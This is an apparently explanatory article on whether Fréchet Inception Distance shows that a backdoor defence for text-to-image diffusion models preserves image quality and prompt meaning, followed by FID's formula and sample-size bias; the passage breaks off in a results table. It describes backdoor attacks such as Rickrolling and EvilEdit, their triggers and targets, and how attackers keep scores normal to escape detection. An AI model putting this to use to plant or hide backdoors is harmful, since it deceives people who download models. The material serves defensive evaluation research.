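# Fréchet Inception Distance as a check that a backdoor defence preserves image quality and prompt meaning

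## Backdoors in image generators and what a defence must preserve

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart two sets of images are, and a lower score means that the sets are more alike. Developers have long used it to compare image generators. Security researchers also report it when they try to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted in a generator, to support the claim that the generator still makes good pictures afterwards. How far the score supports that claim depends on what a defence can damage.

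### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into an image by removing noise step by step. Most backdoor research uses the Stable Diffusion family of models because its developers published the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three modules. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors called the text embedding. An autoencoder translates between full-size images and a compressed version called the latent, which requires less computation. A denoising network, which is a U-Net in the versions most of these experiments use, generates the image by removing noise from the latent.

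Training starts from captioned images. The developers take the latent $z$ of an image, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $z_t$, and adjust the network until it predicts the noise well. The quantity they minimise is the average of

$$\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $t$ says how far the noising has gone and $c$ is the embedding of the caption. Generation runs the other way. The program draws pure noise, the network estimates the noise in it, a sampling rule removes some of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, usually 50 or 100 times, before the autoencoder expands the result into a picture. The random seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. With a new seed the same prompt gives a different picture, so two sets of images from one unchanged model will never match exactly.

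The text enters through the denoising network's cross-attention layers, which link regions of the emerging image to words in the prompt. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes this mechanism as "responsible for assigning visual meaning to text tokens" (words or pieces of words). Stable Diffusion amplifies the prompt's effect at each step by making one prediction with the prompt and one without, then moving further in the direction of the difference between them.

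Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a network with one half for images and one for text. CLIP's developers trained the halves together so that an image and its caption receive similar lists of numbers. The numbers for an image are called its features. Two pictures of dogs on grass should have similar features even if almost none of their pixels match. FID also uses image features, but from a different network, Inception-v3.

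CLIP is therefore both part of the model under attack and a tool for checking that model's output. An evaluator has to keep the two copies separate, because an attacker may have altered the one inside the generator.

### What a backdoor does

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered a copy of Stable Diffusion. Given a prompt about boats on a lake, the altered model generates boats on a lake. If one Latin "o" in the prompt is replaced with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, it generates the singer Rick Astley instead. The Cyrillic letter is the trigger and Astley is the target. A prompt without the trigger is a benign prompt. The clean model is the model before the attack, the backdoored model is the altered one, and the defended model is the result of an attempted repair.

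The usual victim is someone who downloads a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face. Attackers train the model to behave normally on benign prompts so that this person notices nothing. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) assume that the user measures the downloaded model with scores such as FID and accepts it if it does as well as a clean model would. The attacker therefore wants a good FID too. Struppek and colleagues even found that FID improved as they planted more backdoors of the Astley type, up to 32 in one text encoder. A good FID is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, and a defender can report it only as a measure of the defence's side effects.

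Five attacks recur in the tests of defences, and they differ in which part of the model they change. Two work through the text encoder, so that the denoising network receives a false description and draws it faithfully:

- Rickrolling, the attack just described, either replaces the whole scene or adds an attribute such as a black-and-white style.
- Personalisation by Textual Inversion, which Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, studied, attaches a new token to a particular object, so that "beautiful car" yields a Chow Chow dog.

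The other three leave the text encoder alone and alter how the denoising network responds to what it receives:

- BadT2I, by Zhai, Pu and colleagues, stamps a patch on the image, swaps one object for another or changes the style.
- VillanDiffusion makes a chosen word in the caption call up a chosen image.
- EvilEdit redirects a phrase such as "beautiful cat" to another object. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, report that it touches only 2.2% of the model's parameters.

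Researchers measure the strength of a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts whose images show the target. The ASR can depend on how they judge whether an image shows the target. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used both CLIP and the language model GPT-4o as judges. For one Rickrolling trigger under one defence, the ASR was 0.55 with CLIP and 0.28 with GPT-4o.

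ASR also depends on how the prompts are worded. Most of the attacks that Chew and colleagues tested came close to an ASR of 1.00 on short prompts of the form "a photo of" plus the trigger. On longer captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, most weakened sharply and EvilEdit fell to 0. The ASR after a defence therefore means little without the ASR before it, because EvilEdit scores 0 on those captions with no defence at all.

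### Three kinds of defence

Some defences inspect each prompt and refuse the suspicious ones. UFID, by Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), adds unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates an image for each variant and compares the results. A benign prompt should give varied images. If the images are too similar, a trigger is probably forcing them towards one target, and UFID rejects the prompt. Otherwise the user gets the original image.

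*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NDDL, which monitors the denoising process instead. NDDL learns from benign prompts how an image normally develops between steps, and flags a prompt when its image develops differently. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it classified between 96.8% and 99% of prompts correctly, depending on the attack, but neither method removes the backdoor.

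A defence can also rewrite the prompt before the model draws it. PEPPER uses a language model to replace the wording with a description that is distant in meaning but visually similar, and to add a few harmless details. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". This may remove the trigger, but it leaves the attacker's changes to the model's weights in place. The image may also no longer show what the user asked for, since a beige beverage need not be a latte.

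The remaining option is to change the weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, use a detector to find the denoising steps at which the backdoor acts, then retrain the network only at those steps. They report that this disables 98.5% of triggered samples on average, with "only a mild degradation in generation quality". Changing the weights can affect every later image, including images for prompts unrelated to the attack, so a claim that quality degrades only mildly needs a measurement to support it.

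FID applies to defences that rewrite prompts or change weights, because both produce new images for benign prompts. A detector that only refuses prompts creates no new images. When it lets a prompt through, the user receives the image the backdoored model would have made anyway, and when it refuses, there is no image for FID to score. A detector that refused half of all benign prompts at random would get about the same FID as one that refused none, provided the evaluator compared equally many images. If the refusals fell mostly on one subject, such as portraits, the score would change, but only because the mix of subjects had changed. Chew and colleagues therefore report no FID for UFID, noting that the score makes no sense for a detection-only method.

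The drawback of such a detector is that it wrongly refuses some benign prompts, and papers do not always make it easy to find how often this happens. Guan and colleagues report a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.72 for UFID against personalisation, and 0.87 and 0.84 against Rickrolling. Precision normally means the share of refused prompts that contained a trigger, and recall the share of triggered prompts that the detector caught. If the paper uses precision in this sense, about a quarter of the prompts refused in the personalisation test were benign.

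That reading may be wrong, though, because another of their tests has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.67 with an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one, and a detector that always ranks them correctly cannot both miss triggers and raise false alarms at the same threshold. The precision and recall look like averages over benign and triggered prompts, in which case readers cannot calculate the rate of wrongful refusals from them.

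NaviT2I, a detector that Zhai, Li and colleagues present in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, refuses any prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. If benign scores follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, it refuses about 11.5% of benign prompts.

The published results suggest a false-alarm rate of about 11.5% or higher. Against the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole scene, NaviT2I reached an AUROC of 99.9% but classified only 91.2% of 1,000 prompts correctly, half of them benign. With an AUROC that high, nearly all of the 88 errors must be of one type, and the low threshold suggests they are false alarms, which would affect about one benign prompt in six. Even at 11.5%, if one prompt in a thousand carried a trigger, wrongful refusals would outnumber the triggers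 caught by more than a hundred to one, and FID would not reflect these errors.

### Three questions for an evaluation

An evaluation of a defence that returns new images has to check whether the backdoor is off, whether ordinary images are still good, and whether they still show what the user asked for. ASR is used for the first check. FID is usually used for the second, and it compares two sets of images without using any prompts. The third requires comparing each image with its own prompt, and researchers mostly do this with the CLIP score, which is the similarity that CLIP assigns to the pair.

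FID alone cannot show that a defence has preserved prompt meaning, because a defence can damage the meaning of a word without damaging the pictures. Wang, Gu and colleagues warn in *Backdoor Sentinel* that where an attack has redirected "dog" to a zebra, a defence that blindly unlearns the connection can also make the model lose the ordinary concept of a dog.

Suppose a company downloads a model in which the phrase "fluffy dog" produces a zebra. Its engineers retrain the weights to break the link, but the defended model now draws a cat wherever a prompt mentions a dog. They run 1,000 triggered prompts and find no zebras, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 0. The ASR counts only zebras and therefore misses the new error.

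Next the engineers generate images for 10,000 benign captions, of which 300 mention a dog, and compute the FID against the clean model's images for the same captions. The defended model draws cats for the dog captions, but the cats are sharp, well lit and anatomically correct. Since 3% of the pictures have changed subject, the average features move by 3% of the distance between dog pictures and cat pictures, and FID squares that movement. The effect on the score could easily be smaller than the variation between random seeds. The engineers correctly report that the backdoor is gone and image quality is intact, but a customer who types "a dog on a beach" gets a picture of a cat.

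## How FID is computed and what the formula leaves out

The engineers' FID missed the cats because the calculation reduces each set of images to an average and a measure of spread, then measures the distance between the two summaries. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the score to compare generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier family of image generators. The GANs tested on images in that paper turned random numbers into pictures without a prompt, so the score did not have to account for prompts.

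### From images to statistics

The evaluator starts with a reference set, such as real photographs, and a set of generated images. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, lay out the steps:

1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the size on which Inception-v3 was trained. The choice of resizing software can itself change the score.
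2. Run each image through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 features that come out of its last pooling layer.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the features for each set.
4. Put the two means and two covariances into the FID formula.

Inception-v3 is a classifier trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its last pooling layer comes just before the network assigns a category, so the layer's output reflects visual patterns that help tell objects apart. Other feature extractors can replace Inception-v3, but they give different scores.

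Write $f_i$ for the list of 2,048 features of image $i$, and $n$ for the number of images in the set. The mean and covariance are

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - m)(f_i - m)^{\top}.$$

The mean $m$ is a list of 2,048 averages. The covariance $S$ is a symmetric table with 2,048 rows and columns, so it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features tend to rise and fall together. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images to estimate these values, but the score still has a finite-sample bias, an average error that depends on the number of images.

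With $m_1$ and $S_1$ for the reference set and $m_2$ and $S_2$ for the generated set, the formula is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(S_1 + S_2 - 2(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The mean term, $\|m_1 - m_2\|^2$, is the squared straight-line distance between the two averages. It grows when the typical generated image differs from the typical reference image. The rest of the formula is the covariance term, which grows when the two sets of images vary by different amounts or in different ways. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so $\mathrm{Tr}(S_1)$ is the total variance of the reference features. The matrix $(S_1 S_2)^{1/2}$ gives $S_1 S_2$ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariances are equal, this matrix equals that shared covariance, and the covariance term is zero.

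Long before FID was introduced, Dowson and Landau (1982) derived its formula in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*. They derived it for normal distributions (Gaussians), which are bell curves in any number of dimensions. They also showed that the square root of the covariance term is a proper distance between covariance matrices, so the term is zero only when the covariances are equal.

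### Why the formula measures a distance

Each image can be treated as a point with 2,048 coordinates, so the reference images form one cloud of points and the generated images another. One way to measure how far apart the clouds are is to pair every point in one with a point in the other and average the squared distances between partners. A poor pairing makes even identical clouds look far apart, so the natural choice is the pairing with the lowest average. That lowest average is called the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

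For a random pair $X$ and $Y$, one from each cloud, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\|^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(S_1) + \mathrm{Tr}(S_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(K),$$

where $K$ is the covariance between partners. The pairing affects only $K$, so the best pairing is the one that makes $\mathrm{Tr}(K)$ as large as possible. With a single feature, $K$ is the correlation between partners times the two standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so $K$ is at most $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ and the minimum is

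$$(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2.$$

With many features, the largest possible $\mathrm{Tr}(K)$ is $\mathrm{Tr}\left((S_1 S_2)^{1/2}\right)$, which *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) derives. Substituting this value gives the FID formula.

If the features are Gaussian, some pairing reaches this minimum. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) writes this pairing as a map that sends each reference point $x$ to $m_2 + A(x - m_1)$. The map moves the reference cloud's centre to $m_2$ and uses the matrix $A$ to stretch or squeeze the cloud until its covariance is $S_2$. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so the mapped reference cloud matches the generated one, and FID is exactly the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

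Real Inception features cannot be exactly Gaussian, if only because the pooling layer never outputs a negative number. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice in that case, which is to compute the distance between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the data. The resulting score can understate the true squared distance between the distributions but never exceeds it, according to a bound by the mathematician Matthias Gelbrich that is used in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020).

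The formula's result can differ greatly from the true distance. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in one set, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the other. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the formula gives 0, but the true squared distance is about 0.40. An FID of zero therefore means that the means and covariances agree, but the images could still differ in other ways. Heusel and colleagues knew that a full match would require agreement on much more than means and covariances, but used only those two for practical reasons.

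### A two-feature example

Suppose the feature extractor gave only two numbers per image, and the two were uncorrelated in both sets of images. The covariance matrices would then have zeros off the diagonal, and the formula would reduce to the sum of the squared differences in means and the squared differences in standard deviations.

Suppose two reference features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the corresponding generated features have means 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations 1.2 and 1. The difference in means adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the FID and the difference in standard deviations adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.29.

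If the generated set instead has the correct means but the standard deviation of its first feature shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the FID is $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$. If that feature tracked brightness, the pictures would have the right average brightness but only half the usual spread. Moving the feature's mean by half a standard deviation would give the same FID. So would a standard deviation of 1.5, because FID increases when there is too much variety as well as too little.

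FID also measures differences in how features correlate. Suppose all means are still 0 and all standard deviations 1, but the two generated features have a correlation of 0.8 while the real ones are uncorrelated. Each generated feature matches its real counterpart when considered alone, yet the FID is 0.42. This might happen if one feature responded to dogs and the other to grass, and the model had begun to put nearly every dog on a lawn.

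Real comparisons mix these effects. Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the photographs in COCO and got an FID of 14.6. They split the score into contributions from separate directions in feature space, each a weighted combination of the 2,048 features. The largest contribution, 24.0%, came from a direction that runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. The averages differed along this direction because Stable Diffusion produced simpler compositions than those in the photographs.

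The next direction, which accounted for 3.8% of the score, mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings. The generated images matched the photographs on average but had only 0.56 times their variance. In the third direction, which tracked food, they had 1.16 times the variance. The overall score of 14.6 shows none of these differences. A defence could make compositions more cluttered and lighting more uniform, and the two changes could cancel in the score.

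### The tests that introduced the score

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by deliberately damaging photographs. They computed the reference mean and covariance from all of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and compared them with those of 50,000 randomly chosen portraits after applying one type of damage at increasing strength.

| Damage | Levels above zero |
|---|---|
| Random noise blended into the image | 25%, 50% and 75% noise |
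| Blur | Blur width of 1, 2 and 4 |
| Five black rectangles in random places | Size factor of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 relative to the image |
| Swirl, as in a whirlpool | Strength of 1, 2 and 4 |
| Random pixels turned black or white | 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels |
| Portraits replaced with ImageNet pictures | 25%, 50% and 75% of the set |

FID rose with every increase in disturbance in all six tests. The Inception Score, an earlier measure that ignores the reference images, fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. FID also distinguished between training methods. For one type of GAN on CelebA, the method that Heusel and colleagues proposed reached an FID of 12.5, against 21.4 for standard training.

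These tests are good evidence that FID detects heavy damage and ranks it in a sensible order. They are much weaker evidence that it detects the side effects of a backdoor defence. The mildest replacement test changed a quarter of the set, whereas the engineers' defence changed the subject of 3% of the images. The portraits had no captions, so the tests could not show whether FID responds when an image stops matching its prompt.

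### Why FID cannot show that prompt meaning survived

That it does not respond follows directly from the formula. Take $n$ prompts and the $n$ images that a model generated for them. Now shuffle the images, so that prompt $i$ receives the image that belonged to prompt $\pi(i)$, where $\pi$ is any reordering of the numbers from 1 to $n$. The new mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{\pi(i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = m,$$

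because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The covariance is also a sum over images, so it stays the same too. FID depends on the generated images only through their mean and covariance, and hence the shuffled set has exactly the same FID as the original. This holds for any number of images, any reference set and any feature extractor. Every prompt could have the wrong picture and the score would not move.

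In *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) showed that FID does not measure how well images match their captions. Using a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, they swapped captions so that the descriptions fitted worse and worse, until a red bird might have the caption of an ivory one. FID stayed constant throughout, as it must when the photographs don't change.

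A defence will rarely shuffle its outputs so neatly. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a more natural case, in which a model draws a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt. If the prompts mention the two animals equally often, the FID can be close to zero. If the model draws cats for both kinds of prompt, as the engineers' model does, the FID changes because the mix of subjects changes, but it still doesn't measure how many pictures are wrong.

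Trained models can fail in the same way. DeVries and colleagues trained GANs to draw a requested handwritten digit and varied how strongly the training rewarded the correct digit. They report the three settings that came out best on different measures:

| Weight on drawing the correct digit | FID | Share of digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.87 | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 62.39 | 74.9% |
| 5.0 | 115.23 | 98.0% |

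Guessing would get about 10% right, so the output of the model with the best FID barely depended on the request. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in MUNIT, a model that converts images from one type to another. MUNIT produced more realistic faces than a competing model, but those faces did not depend on the input image.

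FID can also get worse when prompt meaning is preserved. If a defence made every picture slightly darker, FID would rise even though the pictures still showed what the prompt asked for.

Some versions of FID include the prompt. DeVries and colleagues attach a list of numbers describing the prompt to each image's features, then apply the usual formula to the longer lists. Swapping captions changes how the image features vary with the prompt numbers, and in the bird test this score rose as the captions got worse. Soloveitchik and colleagues instead compare the reference and generated images for each prompt separately, then average the distances. Koo and colleagues apply this approach to text-to-image models.

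Comparing prompt by prompt also gives rare errors more weight. In the engineers' test, the mean term of FID was $(0.03D)^2 = 0.0009D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the average features of dog pictures and cat pictures. An exact prompt-by-prompt average would give $0.03D^2$, 33 times as much.

In practice, each prompt has too few images for an exact comparison, so Soloveitchik and colleagues assume that the average image features depend linearly on the prompt's features and that the spread of image features is the same for every prompt. If the prompt features do not clearly separate dog captions from the rest, the calculation will again dilute the error.

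### Choosing the reference set

An FID also depends on the reference set that the images are compared with. In a test of a defence, this is usually real photographs, images from the clean model, or images from the backdoored model on benign prompts. Each comparison measures something different, so a score against one set cannot replace a score against another.

FID against real photographs measures how closely the defended model's images resemble photographs of that kind. The evaluator normally uses the photographs' own captions as prompts so that the subjects match. The score needs a baseline, because even a clean model's images differ from the photographs. A defended model's score of 16 against COCO is a small change if the clean model scored 14.6, but a large one if it scored 8. Photographs are also a poor standard for much of what people request. A defence could ruin watercolours and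 cartoons without affecting the score on a test that uses only photographic captions.

When the reference images come from the clean model, FID measures how far the defended model's images are from those the model produced before the attack. *One-Prompt-One-Story* (2025), which is about keeping a character consistent across several images, uses FID this way. It compares a method's images with the base model's own and treats a low score as a sign that the method has had little effect on image quality.

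When a defended model is compared with the original clean model, FID reflects both the side effects of the repair and any that remain from the attack. An improvement in the images raises the score just as damage does. This comparison suits researchers, who plant the backdoor themselves and still have the original. A company with a trusted clean copy of the same model would have little reason to repair the infected one.

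Using the backdoored model's images on benign prompts as the reference isolates what the defence changed. Any defender can generate these images, since they require only the downloaded model. But using them as the reference treats that model's ordinary behaviour as correct. If the attack had made benign images blurrier, a defence that restored their sharpness would get a worse score than one that left them blurry. A defence that did nothing would get the best score, so FID measured this way is useful only alongside the attack success rate.

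When the reference images come from a model, even that same model scores an FID above zero if it generates new images with different random seeds. This score is called the noise floor, and it makes zero a realistic target only if the evaluator reuses the same seeds. A defended model that scores 5 against the clean model may have changed very little if the noise floor is 4.5, or a good deal if it is 1.

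Papers that use real photographs often compare a model's FID scores before and after the defence. Nearly equal scores do not show that the defence changed little, because each score measures only how far the model's images are from the photographs, and two sets of images can be equally far from the photographs but still differ substantially from each other.

In the two-feature example, suppose the photographs have means 0 and 0, the clean model 0.5 and 0, and the defended model −0.5 and 0, with all standard deviations equal to 1. Both models have an FID of 0.25 against the photographs, but an FID of 1 against each other, because their means for the first feature lie on opposite sides of the photographs' mean.

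There is a limit to how far apart they can be. The Wasserstein distance is a metric, as *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes, which means that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. FID is a squared distance, so this rule applies to its square root:

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(\text{clean}, \text{defended})} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(\text{clean}, \text{photos})} + \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(\text{defended}, \text{photos})}.$$

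The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so if the clean and defended models both score 14.6 against the photographs, the FID between them can be anything from 0 to 58.4. Unequal scores are hardly more informative. If the defended model scores 16.6 instead, the FID between them could still be as low as 0.06.

DeVries and colleagues found nearly equal FIDs for two sets of images with different faults. They used BigGAN, a trained GAN that draws a requested ImageNet category, and varied a setting that, when raised, increases variety and reduces fidelity. At a value of 0.5, the FID was 16.5 and a classifier recognised the requested category in 80.8% of the images. At 1.5, the FID was 16.3, but the classifier recognised the category in only 45.9%, while a separate measure of variety rose from 0.380 to 0.644. The images at 0.5 differed from the real photographs because they varied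 too little, and those at 1.5 differed by almost the same amount because many no longer showed the right object.

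## Theory and simulation on sample size

The comparisons so far treated each FID as exact, but evaluators have to estimate it from a limited number of images. They usually use the plug-in estimate, which puts the sample means and covariances into the FID formula. This estimate is too high on average, and the excess can be larger than the change a defender is trying to measure.

### Why few images give a high score

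Suppose an evaluator compares two sets of images from the same unchanged model. The true distance is 0, but by chance the two sets will have slightly different averages and spreads. FID squares these differences, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and the estimate can be above 0 but never below it.

When the true distance is above 0, the estimate is still too high on average. Errors in the sample means raise the mean term, again because the differences are squared. The covariance term is too high because the FID formula subtracts a term built from square roots, which small samples underestimate on average. Suppose a feature's true variance is 1, and a small sample puts it at 0.5 half the time and at 1.5 the other half. The estimated variance is right on average, but the estimated standard deviation averages only 0.97. A single estimate can still fall below the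 true distance by chance.

An idealised case shows how large the effect can be. Take $d = 100$ independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance exactly, and the model matches them perfectly, so the true FID is 0. With $n$ generated images, the expected estimate is about

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d(d+1)}{4n}.$$

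The expected score is 2.6 at 1,000 images and 0.26 at 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, which reflects errors in the estimated covariance, because the evaluator estimates 5,050 distinct covariance entries but only 100 means. If the reference is also a sample of $n$ images from the same model, the expected score roughly doubles.

This example is only an illustration, because real Inception features are correlated and differently scaled. For 2,048 such features as in the example, the formula would give a bias of 105 at 10,000 images. In experiments with real image generators, the bias was about 3.6 with the same number of images.

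Real photographs show the same effect. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, compared the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. Both sets come from the same source, so the distance between them should be close to 0. With 10,000 images, the FID was about 8.1 and still falling as the number of images grew. In the CelebA portrait collection, 25,000 held-out photographs had an FID of 2.25 against others from the same collection.

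### Why equal sample sizes may not be enough

If the bias were the same for every model, evaluators could ignore it by always using the same number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues showed by simulation that this can fail. They invented two models and a reference, each with 2,048 features. To imitate Inception-v3, whose features are never negative, they drew numbers from normal distributions and set the negative ones to zero. This let them calculate the true FIDs and compare them with estimates:

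| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True FID | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |
| Average estimate, 50,000 images | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| Average estimate, 100,000 images | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |

Model 2 is truly better, but at 50,000 images it scored worse in all 100 repetitions. Its bias was about 21, against 11 for Model 1. The standard deviations between repetitions were only 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the test would have made an evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. At 100,000 images the order was right every time. The simulated scores are far higher than those of a good generator, and the true gap is less than 1% of either score. But a defended model and the original may also be that close.

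Bińkowski and colleagues also proved that no formula can remove the bias for every distribution. They considered a mixture that takes a share $\alpha$ of its images from one distribution and the rest from another. If an estimate from $n$ images were always right on average, the true FID of the mixture would have to be a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n$. But the FID contains the mixture's standard deviation, which is a square root and generally not a polynomial.

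They therefore proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which does have an unbiased estimate. KID measures the similarity of each pair of images from their Inception features. It adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Leaving out each image's similarity to itself removes the bias. On CIFAR-10, KID was close to 0 with only 2,000 images per set. Like FID, it does not depend on which prompt produced which image.

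Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found that the bias also differs between real generators. They plotted FID against $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of images, and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Most of these models generated different kinds of pictures, which could explain the different slopes, but two GANs with the same architecture, trained separately, also had different slopes. Which of the two scored better depended on the sample size. Chong and Forsyth concluded that evaluators should never compare generators by FID at a fixed number of images.

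The theory explains why the slope depends on the model. Chen and colleagues analysed the case in which the features are exactly Gaussian and the evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance. Combining their results gives the main part of the bias:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Tr}(S_2) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i + \sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\right].$$

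Here $S_2$ is the covariance of the generated features, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $(S_1S_2)^{1/2}$, the matrix in the FID formula. If the reference and generated covariances are equal, the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the features along their principal components. A pair of components adds little to the last sum if either has a small variance, so the bias is largest when many components have substantial variance. A model that generates more varied images therefore tends to have a larger bias.

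### Extrapolating to an unlimited number of images

FID is nearly linear in $1/N$, so Chong and Forsyth proposed extrapolating it to $1/N = 0$, which corresponds to infinitely many images. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 random subsets with sizes evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000, and fit a straight line to the scores. The line's value at $1/N = 0$ is the estimate, called FID-infinity.

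Nobody can generate infinitely many images to check the result, so they used the same method to predict the FID at 100,000 images from a pool of 50,000. Over 50 repetitions, the predictions were close to the measured score. They advise repeating the whole procedure to see how much the estimate varies.

Chen and colleagues give a version that needs only two subsets. Split $N$ images into one group of $N/3$ and another of $2N/3$, and compute

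$$2 \times \mathrm{FID}(2N/3) - \mathrm{FID}(N/3).$$

If the bias is $a/n$ for some constant $a$, it is $3a/(2N)$ for the larger group and $3a/N$ for the smaller one. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 0. In the 100-feature example with 3,000 images, the two groups would have FIDs of about 1.3 and 2.6 on average, and the formula would give roughly the true value of 0.

The cancellation is only approximate because the bias also contains smaller terms in $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and so on. These matter when there are many features and few images. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 equally variable features with a true distance of 5 and 100,000 samples. The plug-in estimate averaged 37.9. Fitting a straight line gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance. The standard deviations across repetitions were only 0.01 and 0.03, respectively.

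Chen and colleagues propose two methods that remove more of the bias. One of them, VALE (Variance-Aware Linear Extrapolation), fits a curve instead of a straight line, so it can also cancel the $1/n^2$ term or higher-order terms. It gives more weight to the larger subsets because their scores vary less. A higher-order curve leaves less bias but follows random variation more closely.

RTD (Relative Taylor Debiasing) uses some of the images to make a rough estimate of the generated covariance and the rest to calculate a series of corrections to the distance, without extrapolation. The corrections involve squares and higher powers of the error in the rough estimate. Squaring a noisy measurement of that error would give too large a result on average, so RTD multiplies measurements from separate batches of images, which avoids the bias because their noise is independent. In the simulation with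 5,000 features, its average estimate was 4.9.

For Gaussian features on a fixed scale, Chen and colleagues proved that the bias of the plug-in estimate is at most of order $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images, and that some cases reach this rate. The variance is at most of order $d/n + d^2/n^2$, so with thousands of features, bias is usually the larger problem. In the worst case, doubling the number of features quadruples the number of images the plug-in estimate needs for the same accuracy. A straight-line extrapolation needs about 2.8 times as many, and RTD needs twice as many, which is the best any method can achieve.

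These rates leave out constant factors, so an evaluator can't use them to work out how many images to generate. The proofs also assume Gaussian features, but Inception features aren't Gaussian. The upward bias doesn't depend on that assumption, but its size does, so the methods need testing on real images.

### Errors on real images

Chen and colleagues ran that test with seven generators trained on ImageNet, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build an image one part at a time. They generated 550,000 images from each and extracted features with Inception-v3, CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They used the first 300,000 images to estimate the true distance and tune VALE, and split the other 250,000 into five blocks of 50,000 for testing.

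The true distances are unknown, so the errors below are differences from the RTD estimate at 300,000 images. For Inception features, FID-infinity agreed with that estimate to within 0.01 on average. The plug-in estimate was still 0.12 away, even with 300,000 images. The table gives the typical error for Inception features, averaged over the seven generators:

| Images | Plug-in | FID-infinity | VALE, order 2 | RTD |
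|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
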